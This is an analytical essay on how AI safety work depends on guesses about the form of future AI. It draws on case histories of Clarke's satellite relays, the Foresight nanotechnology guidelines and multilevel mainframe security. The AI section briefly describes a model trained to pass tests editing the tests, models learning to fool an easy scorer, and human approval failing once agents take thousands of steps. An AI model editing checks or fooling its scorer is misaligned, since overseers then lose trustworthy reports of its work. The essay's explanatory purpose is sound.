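# Safety research that bets on the wrong form of advanced AI

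## Function, form and why safety work depends on form

Much AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers have to make assumptions about how those systems will work, such as what kind of network they will run on, how developers will train them, and whether they will act alone for weeks or answer one question at a time. Some of these assumptions will be wrong. Forecasters have often correctly predicted what a technology would do but misjudged how engineers would build it. A safeguard made for one design may be of little use on another.

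### Clarke's relay stations

In October 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed in *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* that repeaters in space could carry television and telephone signals around the world. A television transmitter of the time served an area about a hundred miles across. A chain of relays on the ground needed a repeater every fifty miles or less and could not cross an ocean.

A body that circles the earth in an orbit with a radius of 42,000 km takes exactly 24 hours to go round. If it orbits above the equator, it stays over the same spot, so an aerial on the ground can stay pointed at it. One station covers half the globe at most, so Clarke proposed three, above longitudes 30° E, 150° E and 90° W, linked by radio or optical beams. He calculated that a simple aerial at that distance needs a power in watts of 37.6 times the square of the field strength at the ground, in microvolts per metre.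 The American standard for FM radio was 50 microvolts per metre, which requires 94 kW. Reflectors that aim the signal at the earth cut this about eightyfold, to about 1.2 kW, compared with the 3 kW or so that the London television service used to reach less than fifty miles.

Clarke also gave the station living quarters, laboratories and a regular rocket service to relieve and supply the crew, but the satellites that followed had no crew. The blog post *On John R. Pierce, Or The Satellite Has Two Daddies* (2011) recounts that John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a proposal for an uncrewed relay in 1955. The American satellite Syncom reached the 24-hour orbit in 1963, and in April 1965 the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) launched Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite.

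The popular explanation for why Clarke wanted people on board is that vacuum tubes, which amplified signals before the transistor, wore out. CBS News, in *The day Arthur C. Clarke helped invent the future*, reported that Clarke expected crews to replace used tubes from time to time. According to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), he speculated that the stations might be fifty years away, partly because radio tubes were unreliable. Neither remark is in the 1945 article, where Clarke never explains what the crew is for. The closest the article comes to the fifty-year estimate is a report that the Germans thought a similar project possible within fifty to a hundred years.

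Clarke gave his own explanation later, in a foreword to Tedeschi's *Live Via Satellite* (1989). He had pictured fairly large structures with maintenance and operating crews, and had not foreseen that miniaturisation, above all the transistor, would let small robots do the work. So he remembered maintenance as the reason for the crews, and the tubes are a plausible guess at what needed maintaining. But the transistor explains only part of the change. David Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history for NASA, notes that the three early satellite types (Telstar, Relay and Syncom) all carried travelling-wave tubes as their basic communications component. Engineers had replaced some tubes and made others that could run unattended for a long time.

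In the article, Clarke also expected that uncrewed, radio-controlled rockets would circle the earth within a few years and broadcast scientific data, but he did not use an uncrewed satellite for the relay.

### Function, form and dominant design

Engineers have a fairly exact way to describe what a device is for. *Functions and failures*, by Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, follows a classical design method that defines a function as a verb plus an object, where the object is a flow of material, energy or signal. The description has to fit every technical solution, including those nobody has invented. An engineer would therefore write "relay signals" rather than "staff a relay station", which assumes a particular solution.

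Function is what a technology does for its users or to the world, whatever it is made of. Form is how the technology is built and organised. Clarke's article covers both. The orbit, the three stations and the power estimate follow from gravity, geometry and radio physics, so they hold for any relay at that height, crewed or not. The living quarters and the supply rockets hold only for a crewed station. Transfer is the degree to which a method or finding made for one form still works on another, and most of Clarke's work transferred very well.

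A third term, dominant design, refers to the form that most makers of a technology adopt after a period of competing designs. Communications satellites went through such a period. According to Whalen, NASA experimented with Echo, a passive satellite that only reflected signals, while AT&T and RCA built repeaters for medium orbits and Hughes Aircraft built one for the 24-hour orbit. COMSAT raised $200 million, which seemed enough for dozens of medium-orbit satellites, but then bought from Hughes. From 1965 the 24-hour orbit was the only choice. Murmann and Frenken (2006) report that a central idea in research on dominant designs is that once one emerges, makers shift effort from new kinds of product to better ways of producing the one they have.

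A dominant design can also lose its dominance. The US Defense Department cancelled its Advent satellite in 1962, and the cancellation discredited several of Advent's features, including a way of holding the craft steady without spinning it. Hughes did well with spinning satellites for decades, but in the early 1990s it switched to designs much like Advent. In the same decade, Motorola and others returned to low orbits for satellite telephones.

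Forecasters usually make mistakes like Clarke's by assuming that a future machine will have the limits of present components. A Project Syndicate essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Sputnik collected several more examples from spaceflight. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun expected a telescope in orbit and thought astronauts would have to visit it to change the film. Early plans for military reconnaissance stations put soldiers on board. In each case, people were meant to do a job that no component of the day could do, but that electronic sensors and integrated circuits later did.

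Some evidence for the same diagnosis comes from outside spaceflight. *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2019) revisited a forecasting exercise on medical devices five years later. The experts had wrongly expected some technologies and missed others, and the paper traces both errors to a failure to keep reasoning in terms of function. This was one exercise in one industry, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

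### How often forecasters miss the form

Stories like Clarke's can't show how common it is either, because people tend to retell forecasts that were mostly right but oddly wrong in one part, rather than those that were unremarkably right or wrong throughout. They also simplify the details, as they did with the tubes. Estimating the rate requires a set of forecasts that were written down in advance and all scored, including the correct ones, by someone other than the forecaster.

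One such set comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts. The 82 who took part were divided into six panels on subjects such as automation, space and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds, the members learned how the group had answered and why some of them disagreed, and they could revise their dates. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that the method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

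The space panel expected a global satellite communication system in the late 1960s, and global coverage came in July 1969. The automation panel expected facsimile machines to print newspapers and magazines in the home. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, makes this his main example of a missed form. Newspapers now reach the home through general-purpose computers, which do many other things as well. The survey does not include general-purpose computing, the internet or mobile phones.

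Evans is right about the form and perhaps a little hard on the panels. Their lists include a central data storage facility with wide access for information retrieval, and a direct link from shops to banks to check credit and record transactions. The internet now performs both functions, though the experts imagined a separate installation for each.

Reviewers have judged the survey's overall accuracy very differently. Melissa Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, judged for RAND that many of the predictions had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter rule, under which a forecast counted as a success only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1964 for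 1984, for example, had to come true between 1978 and 1990. About one in six of the survey's forecasts met this standard, compared with 37 per cent of the technology forecasts across all sixteen documents Mullins examined.

Kott and Perconti (2018) found a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to score 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about information (sensing, command, electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical effects (guns, armour, vehicles) averaged 0.65. Part of the gap between this study and Mullins's must come from the scoring rules, because Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a working system existed by 2020, however early it had appeared, and they allowed partial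 credit.

None of these studies counts errors of form separately, because forecasters rarely state which parts of a description are essential. Kott and Perconti point out that a forecast may refer to a component, to a complete system, or to a capability that some unspecified system will provide, and their markers had to guess which was meant. They also left out every technology that arrived unpredicted, which they call a profound limitation of their study and of the field.

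A weapon forecast in the RAND survey shows how much it can matter whether a forecast is read by function or by form. Mullins had trouble with a forecast of light rocket-type arms for soldiers by 1984, because the bazooka had existed since 1942. The full entry in Gordon and Helmer's list describes a cheap, silent, plastic weapon with projectiles that a soldier lights with a match. Its function was already twenty years old but its form was entirely different, and a scorer who looks only at dates cannot record that difference.

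In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (2026), the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen marked 23 of his own predictions from papers of 1993 and 1996, which is the closest thing to a score for forecasts of form. The later paper, written with Don Gentner, argued that people would stop giving computers exact commands and would describe what they wanted instead. Nielsen's average was 71 per cent, with predictions about language and delegation scoring 90 to 95 and those about virtual reality and eye-tracking 50 to 60. Both papers missed the mechanism. Nielsen and Gentner believed that a computer could act intelligently only on information that people had first labelled and structured for it. Neural networks instead learned from masses of unlabelled text, and neither paper mentions machine learning. Someone trying in 1996 to make the predicted interface safe would probably have written checks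 on the labels and hand-made rules, which a neural network doesn't have.

Nielsen concludes that claims about human needs outlast claims about hardware. His own marks only partly support this. He gave the lowest, 25 per cent, to a prediction about people, that the new interfaces would suit experts who had spent years learning them. He was also marking his own work, as he admits. The essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* goes further, arguing that in many or even most cases people use a technology in ways its inventors never had in mind. Observers expected railways to replace horses, for instance, but the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905 because goods still had to get to the station. On this evidence, predictions about function are safer than predictions about form, but they can still be wrong.

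### Alignment, language models and agents

AI alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour that looks right on the cases they checked but goes wrong elsewhere. For example, a system rewarded for making a program pass its tests may learn to repair programs, but it may also learn to edit the tests.

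Most leading AI systems in 2026 are built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Its training has two main stages.

In pre-training, the network reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program shifts all the weights very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a fair amount of reasoning. Researchers also call such a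 model a foundation model because it can serve as the starting point for many different tasks.

A network that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. Developers therefore tune it to be helpful, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and the training program adjusts it towards those that score a higher reward. In rough outline, an LLM writes several answers to the same request and a scorer gives each one a number. The scorer may be a second model that has learned people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether the code runs. The training program then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less so. Whereas pre-training rewards resemblance to existing text, RL rewards whatever the scorer scores highly, so if the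 scorer is easy to fool, the model can learn to fool it.

An agent is a system that takes a goal, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again until it judges the task finished. An LLM becomes an agent when software lets it issue commands (search the web, run a program, send a message) and feeds the results back to it as text. This is a matter of degree, since a chatbot that looks up one fact is barely an agent, while a system that spends two days rewriting a company's software clearly is. Theorists often use the word more strictly, for something that holds its own goals and acts consistently to achieve them. Early alignment theory relied on a model of that kind, the ideal rational agent.

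An LLM pre-trained on text, tuned with RL and run as an agent is the nearest thing AI now has to a dominant design, but it is unclear whether that design will last.

### Four ways the form can vary

A form assumption is a claim about the form of future AI that must be true for a piece of safety work to be useful. Sometimes researchers state the assumption, but more often their method relies on it without anyone noticing. AI systems can differ in at least four ways that matter here, and some safety methods depend on each of them.

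The architecture is the way the network's parts connect. Nearly all LLMs today are transformers, a design in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network by examining its internals, and some of it studies what particular attention heads do. One well-studied kind of head detects when a sequence from earlier in the text is repeating and predicts that it will continue the same way. A network without attention heads may well do the same job, but it would use different components, and researchers would have to identify them from scratch.

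Training varies too. One proposal for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is to filter the pre-training text, for example by removing papers on how to make a pathogen more infectious. This works only if the model gets nearly all its knowledge in one large training run, from text the developer controls. If a later system keeps learning after release, from what it reads and experiences, the filter covers only its initial training.

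Human approval is the plainest example of a safeguard that depends on the degree of autonomy. The system proposes a step, and nothing happens until a person has read it and agreed. This is a strong safeguard for an assistant that proposes ten steps a day. When an agent takes several thousand an hour, the reviewer ends up approving steps without reading them, and the safeguard gives little protection. This can happen even when both products use the same model.

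Finally, a capability may belong to one system or to many. A group of models may be able to do what no member could do alone, for example when a thousand copies divide a task among themselves, or when models from different companies trade and negotiate with one another. When developers test a model before release, they usually test it alone, checking whether it can write a working cyberattack or will deceive its user. Such tests assume that the danger comes from a single system, so they give little warning of what a group could do.

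### What a wrong guess costs

A company that misjudges form loses sales. Poor sales would have led a maker of home facsimile newspapers to switch products or go out of business. Safety researchers get no such signal, because if the hazard they prepared for never appears, they seem to have succeeded. Hazards depend on form at least as much as products do, so a wrong guess can also leave researchers unprepared for the hazard that does appear.

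An engineer who read Clarke in 1946 and wanted to make the relay stations safe would sensibly have worked on air leaks, radiation, fire and a way to get the crew home. Even if the work was careful and concerned the right orbit, almost none of it would have applied to Early Bird, which had no crew. The problem with uncrewed satellites is that nobody is aboard to repair them. In his 1989 foreword, Clarke complained of dead spacecraft that a mechanic with a screwdriver could fix, and satellites that nobody can repair or bring down have since become a hazard to others. An engineer who assumed there would be a crew would have had little reason to think about abandoned satellites.

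Waiting until the form is clear also has risks, because some safety methods take years to develop. If the pattern that Murmann and Frenken describe holds, makers put their money into producing a dominant design more efficiently once it has emerged, so a safeguard that requires a different design arrives late and someone has to pay for the change. Researchers who worried about self-copying nanomachines started early and wrote safety rules for them decades before anyone could build one.

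## Grey goo: safety rules for self-copying nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed making things by joining molecules under mechanical control, placing every atom where the design requires. He called this nanotechnology, and later molecular manufacturing, because others had begun using "nanotechnology" for fine particles and thin coatings. It was meant to turn cheap chemicals into nearly any solid object, such as a computer, a spacecraft part or a medical device the size of a cell.

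In 1986, Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing as the work of assemblers, robots the size of bacteria that carry their own instructions and can build more robots like themselves. Vast numbers of them would work together on a product. Most of the safety work that followed was about the copying, which is a feature of this design and not a requirement of molecular manufacturing.

### Why assemblers had to copy themselves

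A single assembler would work very fast but make too little material to be of much use. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of such designs, reproduces Drexler's picture of a molecular arm that completes about a million operations a second and adds a couple of atoms each time. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, the arm performs roughly 3 × 10¹³ operations. Two carbon atoms weigh about 4 × 10⁻²³ grams, so the arm's yearly output is about a billionth of a gram.

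Making a kilogram a year would take about a trillion arms. Nobody could build them one by one, but a machine that copies itself could produce that many in forty doublings, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. An assembler containing a billion atoms would need 500 million operations, or a little over eight minutes, to build a copy, so forty doublings would take less than six hours.

An assembler that escaped and kept copying itself could, in theory, consume the living world and leave only a mass of assemblers, which Drexler called grey goo. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) explains that such a machine would have to carry complete directions for building itself, use living matter as raw material, move around, and have no built-in limit. Drexler had argued in 1986 that a sensibly designed assembler would be harmless because it would require specially prepared materials. In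 *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he recalled that he had described the worst case anyway because he feared people would be too excited about the benefits to think about the risks.

### The Foresight Guidelines

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. In February 1999, it held a workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Monterey, California, to draft rules for researchers. The participants used the rules American biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s as their precedent. They published the first public version in June 2000. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) said full development was still decades away.

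The central rule in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The *Guidelines* recommend making a replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that it would run out if it escaped, or letting it copy itself only while it receives a broadcast signal. They also recommend programming in a date on which it stops working, or routing its control signals so that no part can function by itself.

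Another rule was meant to keep the machines from evolving. If a machine copies its own blueprint, a small error may produce a slightly different machine that still works, and over many generations the variants that copy themselves best will take over. The drafters wanted any onboard blueprint encrypted so that a single copying error would scramble the whole plan. A faulty copy would then have no usable instructions to pass on.

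The Guidelines also called for developers to keep audit trails, guard their designs, and share the means of developing molecular manufacturing only with those who had agreed to the Guidelines. Insurers might offer discounts to organisations that complied. The group did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

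These rules were all voluntary. The first company to support the Guidelines was Zyvex, which employed Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had both helped draft them. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought the rules perhaps "a bit too cautious" but expected that people could relax them with experience, as biologists had. Biologists, though, had experiments to learn from. Jacobstein (2006), the Guidelines' main editor, admitted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance difficult.

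The public debate was much louder. While the drafters were still discussing whether their text was ready, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* in April 2000 about the dangers of self-replicating technologies. The drafters invited him to their next session, where he suggested an insurance requirement. But Joy thought people should give up the technology altogether, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought the idea to a wider audience. In Britain, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo, according to *Physics World*.

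Joy's position makes more sense given that everyone pictured molecular manufacturing as depending on self-copying machines. If it does depend on them, the only sure way to avoid them is to give up molecular manufacturing.

### From assemblers to factories

Drexler had described a different design about seven years before the workshop, in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). This design, later called a nanofactory, does the same job as a swarm of assemblers, but its working parts are fixed in place.

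The molecular arms stand in rows beside conveyor belts. Each arm performs one specialised task on a piece before the belt carries it on, and none of the arms can build a copy of itself. Larger machines join the resulting blocks into bigger blocks, and still larger machines join those. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's example has ten stages, each handling larger parts more slowly than the one before, and makes a product of about a kilogram in about an hour.

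Because the arms are fixed, they don't need most of what a free assembler would have to carry. They don't have to find or digest raw material, since the factory takes in a prepared solution of small organic molecules and sorts them at the entrance. They don't need a blueprint, because a computer sends the instructions from outside. They also don't need a way to move, and the whole factory would be about as mobile as a desktop printer. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compares an arm removed from the factory to a light bulb out of its socket, since both would be inert.

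Drexler's main reason for the change was engineering. He later called the self-copying approach needlessly complex and inefficient (Drexler, 2006, *Engines of Creation 2.0*). The early proposals had followed biology, where each cell carries everything it needs to reproduce, but the tools in a factory don't each need to contain a whole factory. He went on to make a related case about AI, arguing for tools and services instead of agents.

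The trillion arms would be built by having one factory make the parts for the next. Drexler's example factory weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour, so if it could make all its own components, it could produce a second factory in about an hour. Factories could therefore still multiply by doubling, as self-copying nanomachines would, but only while somebody keeps supplying feedstock and instructions.

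Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler distinguished self-replicating machines from autoproductive systems in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). A self-replicating machine contains everything it needs to copy itself, including the plans. An autoproductive system, such as a nanofactory, can make another of its kind, but only with outside direction and materials. They concluded that people could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, since manufacturing would not require one. A runaway replicator remained physically possible, but someone would have to build it on purpose, with great difficulty and little incentive.

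Phoenix and Drexler considered ordinary weapons the larger danger. A factory that makes a kilogram of almost anything in an hour, and can make more factories, could arm a country very quickly. Such weapons would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract funding, and Phoenix warned that they could lead to an arms race or war. This danger comes from being able to make nearly anything quickly and cheaply, so it would exist with assemblers too.

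### What the rules were worth after the change

Several of the safeguards from 2000 describe a nanofactory rather well.

| Recommendation in 2000 | Purpose with free assemblers | In a nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" | An escaped machine starves | The factory already needs prepared feedstock |
| Copy only on a broadcast signal | An escaped machine stops copying | An outside computer already sends the instructions |
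| Encrypt the blueprint so that errors destroy it | Faulty copies cannot evolve | The arms carry no blueprint |
| Route control signals so that parts cannot work alone | A detached part does nothing | A detached arm does nothing |
| Keep audit trails and limit who gets the technology | People can trace and contain replicators | Somebody still has to do this, at some cost |

An assembler needs extra engineering to have the safeguards in the first four rows, and a careless or hurried developer might leave them out. In a nanofactory of the kind Drexler described, they are part of how the machine works. This is a very good outcome for a safety rule, but the Guidelines deserve little credit for it, because the factory design came first and Drexler chose it largely for efficiency. The Guidelines did list the properties that make a replicator dangerous, and that list remained a useful check on the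 new design.

The rules also still apply to anyone who does build a replicator. Version 4 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, from 2004, tells developers not to use self-replicating machines in manufacturing, but keeps the old safeguards for such machines, "if any". The rules are weakest in this case because someone who sets out to build a runaway replicator is unlikely to follow a voluntary code. Jacobstein's 2006 version therefore recommended monitoring and defences against terrorists who might try to build one.

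The change did more harm to the rules about people. Martine Rothblatt drew the Guidelines as a flowchart, and its first question is whether the technology replicates itself. If it doesn't, the flowchart permits nearly everything, provided it is ecologically healthy and does not threaten national security. A nanofactory therefore passes at the first step, even though it is the machine that could make weapons in bulk.

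Version 4 went further in the same direction. In 2000 the drafters had wanted to limit the means of developing any molecular manufacturing to responsible parties. In 2004 they narrowed that limit, the rule most relevant to an arms race, to self-replicating systems and exempted special-purpose systems that don't replicate. Yet Phoenix and Drexler, in a paper that same year, had identified misuse of non-replicating factories as the main concern. Version 4 did discuss weapons and noted that existing treaties might not cover them, and it would have let governments restrict a system whose abilities posed a specific risk. By 2006 Jacobstein was writing that the primary risks lay in what people manufactured, not in the factory itself.

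The larger loss was probably attention. Drexler complained that grey goo had diverted people from strategic competition, and said that with hindsight he would have chosen a duller name and described factories sooner. In his 2006 account, the fear also made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in American research funding for a decade, because scientists who worked on particles and coatings wanted to avoid any association with it. Drexler was harmed by this, so his account of their motives needs some caution. Still, the public picture clearly lagged far behind the design, and the Guidelines did little to correct it. Drexler attended the 1999 workshop, but the resulting text still concentrated on replicators.

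### Critics of the whole technology

Some scientists thought there was nothing to make safe because self-copying nanomachines would never exist. The best known was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and chemist at Rice University. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he answered the question of when Drexler's robots would arrive with "never". He argued that a tool made of atoms would be too bulky to control all the atoms in a reaction (the "fat fingers" problem) and that atoms would stick to it instead of going where they should ("sticky fingers").

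Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in a chosen position, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until then. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. He argued that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, that the enzymes we know need water, and that machinery that works in water can't make steel or silicon crystals. He thought very few reactions would work reliably by position alone.

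Smalley aimed much of this criticism at self-copying "nanobots", and in his last letter he accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". He had just read thirty school essays on nanotechnology, nearly half of which assumed that such robots were possible. But as Freitas and Merkle point out, his chemical objections apply to any machine that builds by position, whether or not it copies itself. A nanofactory depends on that chemistry as much as an assembler does, so replacing assemblers with nanofactories did not answer his objections. Other sceptics concentrated on the robots. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a London workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible.

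The Guidelines had a small, indirect influence on the official review that followed. Their wording influenced an amendment to a nanotechnology bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2003. The amendment called for a study of safety standards, including standards for self-replicating machines. The final law instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible, which the National Research Council addressed in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee found it very difficult to predict how reliable such manufacturing systems would be, and found no experiments to support a prediction (the passage is reproduced in Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*). Drexler welcomed the review as a return to realism because the committee recommended experiments, though it did not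 endorse his design.

Nobody has yet built an assembler or a nanofactory. In Clarke's case, engineers launched satellites that plainly had no crew, whereas here one forecast replaced another, largely through the work of the same person. The argument that a factory is simpler than a swarm is a good one, but it is untested, and a third form might have hazards that neither set of rules covers.

The products that reached the market as nanotechnology were fine particles, nanotubes and coatings, which have little in common with either design. Their main known hazard is that people may inhale them or absorb them through the skin. The Guidelines of 2000 do not specifically address this hazard. Version 4 added precautions against inhaling carbon nanotubes and called for early work on the toxicity of nanomaterials.

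## Computer security built for shared mainframes

Computer security has a much fuller record than molecular manufacturing, whose safety rules nobody has been able to check against a real machine. From about 1970, the US military paid researchers to secure one form of computer, a large machine that many people used at once. The researchers had a clear problem, a mathematical definition of success and, later, a government centre to check the results. By the time their strongest products were ready, the intended customers were buying desktop computers and linking them in networks.

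### One machine, many clearances

Early computers ran one user's job at a time, so an agency could protect secret data by keeping the machine in a locked vault. Time-sharing, which MIT and others developed around 1960, let about two dozen people work at once from terminals in other rooms, with their programs and data in the same memory. Universities mainly wanted to stop one program from overwriting another, but the armed forces also had to stop people from reading data they weren't cleared to see.

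*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes two of the Air Force's requirements. The Military Airlift Command mostly carried ordinary cargo and passengers, but it occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to manage both kinds of flight on a mainframe that people without clearances also used. A data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. Both needed multilevel security, which keeps information of several classifications on one system without letting it reach people who lack the clearance for it.

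The alternative was to give each classification level its own machine, or its own hours on a shared one. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James P. Anderson estimated that the lack of secure multilevel systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The research assumed that people with different clearances had to share computers because computers were expensive, and this assumption was therefore also the reason for funding it.

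### The reference monitor

Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the Anderson panel, had seen organisations spend millions of dollars repairing flaws in their systems, only for test teams to break in again. A team's failure to break in didn't prove a system secure, because a more imaginative team might have succeeded. The panel proposed building security around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program is allowed to do.

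The panel set three requirements for the monitor. It must mediate every access, because an attacker will use any route around it. It must resist tampering, because a program that can alter the monitor can grant itself permission. It must also be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure it has no gaps.

Schell called the software that does this job a security kernel. It sits between the hardware and the rest of the operating system, so a flaw there should not let a program bypass the checks. MITRE, a research centre that advised the Air Force, built a trial kernel for a minicomputer. The kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

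### No reading up, no writing down

A kernel also needs rules to enforce, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out at MITRE between 1972 and 1976. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains how they work. A subject is a user or a program running on a user's behalf, and an object is something like a file. Every subject and object has a level L: 0 for Unclassified, 1 for Confidential, 2 for Secret and 3 for Top Secret.

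- No reading up: a subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No writing down: a subject that can read an object o₁ may at the same time write to an object o₂ only if L(o₂) ≥ L(o₁).

Suppose an analyst with Secret clearance opens a Secret file on ship movements in a text editor. An enemy has altered the editor so that it quietly copies whatever it opens into an unclassified file. The first rule doesn't prevent this, because the analyst is allowed to read the file and the editor runs with the analyst's clearance. The second rule blocks the copy, because the editor can't write to a level 0 file while it has a level 2 file open.

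| Level of the file | Can the editor read it? | Can it write to it with the Secret file open? |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret (3) | No | Yes |
| Secret (2) | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential (1) | Yes | No |
| Unclassified (0) | Yes | No |

The kernel can stop the leak without checking whether the editor can be trusted. These rules are mandatory, so the analyst can't waive them. Under discretionary control, by contrast, a file's owner decides who else may use it.

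Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts in a secure state, as they defined it, remains secure if every change of state obeys the rules. An evaluator could therefore check each kind of operation instead of trying to imagine every attack. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory responded with a hypothetical System Z, which answers any request by lowering everything to the lowest security level. McLean claimed that the theorem holds for System Z, even though everyone can then read everything. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, it is still disputed whether this refutes the model.

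Real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages printing has to read Top Secret documents and also send unclassified ones to an unclassified queue, which the second rule forbids. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted subjects", and then had to verify both the kernel and these programs.

Information could also leak without anyone writing to a file. Most shared systems don't let one user change a file while another is reading it. A hostile program with Top Secret data can open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, while an accomplice keeps trying to change the file and records each failed attempt as a 1. Researchers called this a covert channel, and found that in practice they could slow such channels but not remove them all. Some designers accepted a leak of one bit per second. The Multics developer Tom Van Vleck points out, in a comment printed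 in Neumann (2024), *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, that a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about two minutes at that rate. The channel exists because the users share a machine, so two unconnected computers don't have it.

### The Orange Book

The Air Force stopped its kernel work in 1976. Steve Walker, a Defense Department official, then changed the plan so that the government would publish security criteria and evaluate products that companies were making for the general market. The Anderson panel had barely considered that market. Lipner notes that its report assumes the government will issue specifications and suppliers will build to them.

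In 1981 the Defense Department set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA). The centre published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983, and the final version is dated December 1985 (NIST, 1985). The Orange Book ranked products in seven classes.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | – |
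| C1 | Users control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records users' actions and clears storage before reuse | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, with mandatory rules based on them | 28 |
| B2 | A clear, documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal demonstration that the design fits the model | 4 |

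Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. These counts are sums of Lipner's yearly figures, which include some products several times because their makers submitted new versions. The centre had expected companies to start with low ratings and work up to higher ones, and its staff called B1 "training wheels". By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or higher: Multics, a time-sharing system designed for security from the start, and Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1. By then the centre had adopted the slogan "C2 by '92".

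For A1, a company had to use approved software tools to show that the product's specification was consistent with the security model, but it did not have to prove that the program matched the specification. The drafters had planned a further class, A2, for proof of the code itself, but the tools were too slow. On one early project, trained specialists verified two to six lines a day. At that rate, one person would have needed roughly seven to twenty years to verify SCOMP's kernel of about 10,000 lines.

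Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the main theorem-proving programs, called proof of the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who worked on such proofs at SRI International, replied that a proof of the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that a product will change before anyone finishes proving all of it. Both had a point. On an early project at the System Development Corporation, the programmers finished before the mathematicians, who ended up deriving the specification from the code.

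Even the more limited proof took years. The same company began developing Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, in 1984. Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

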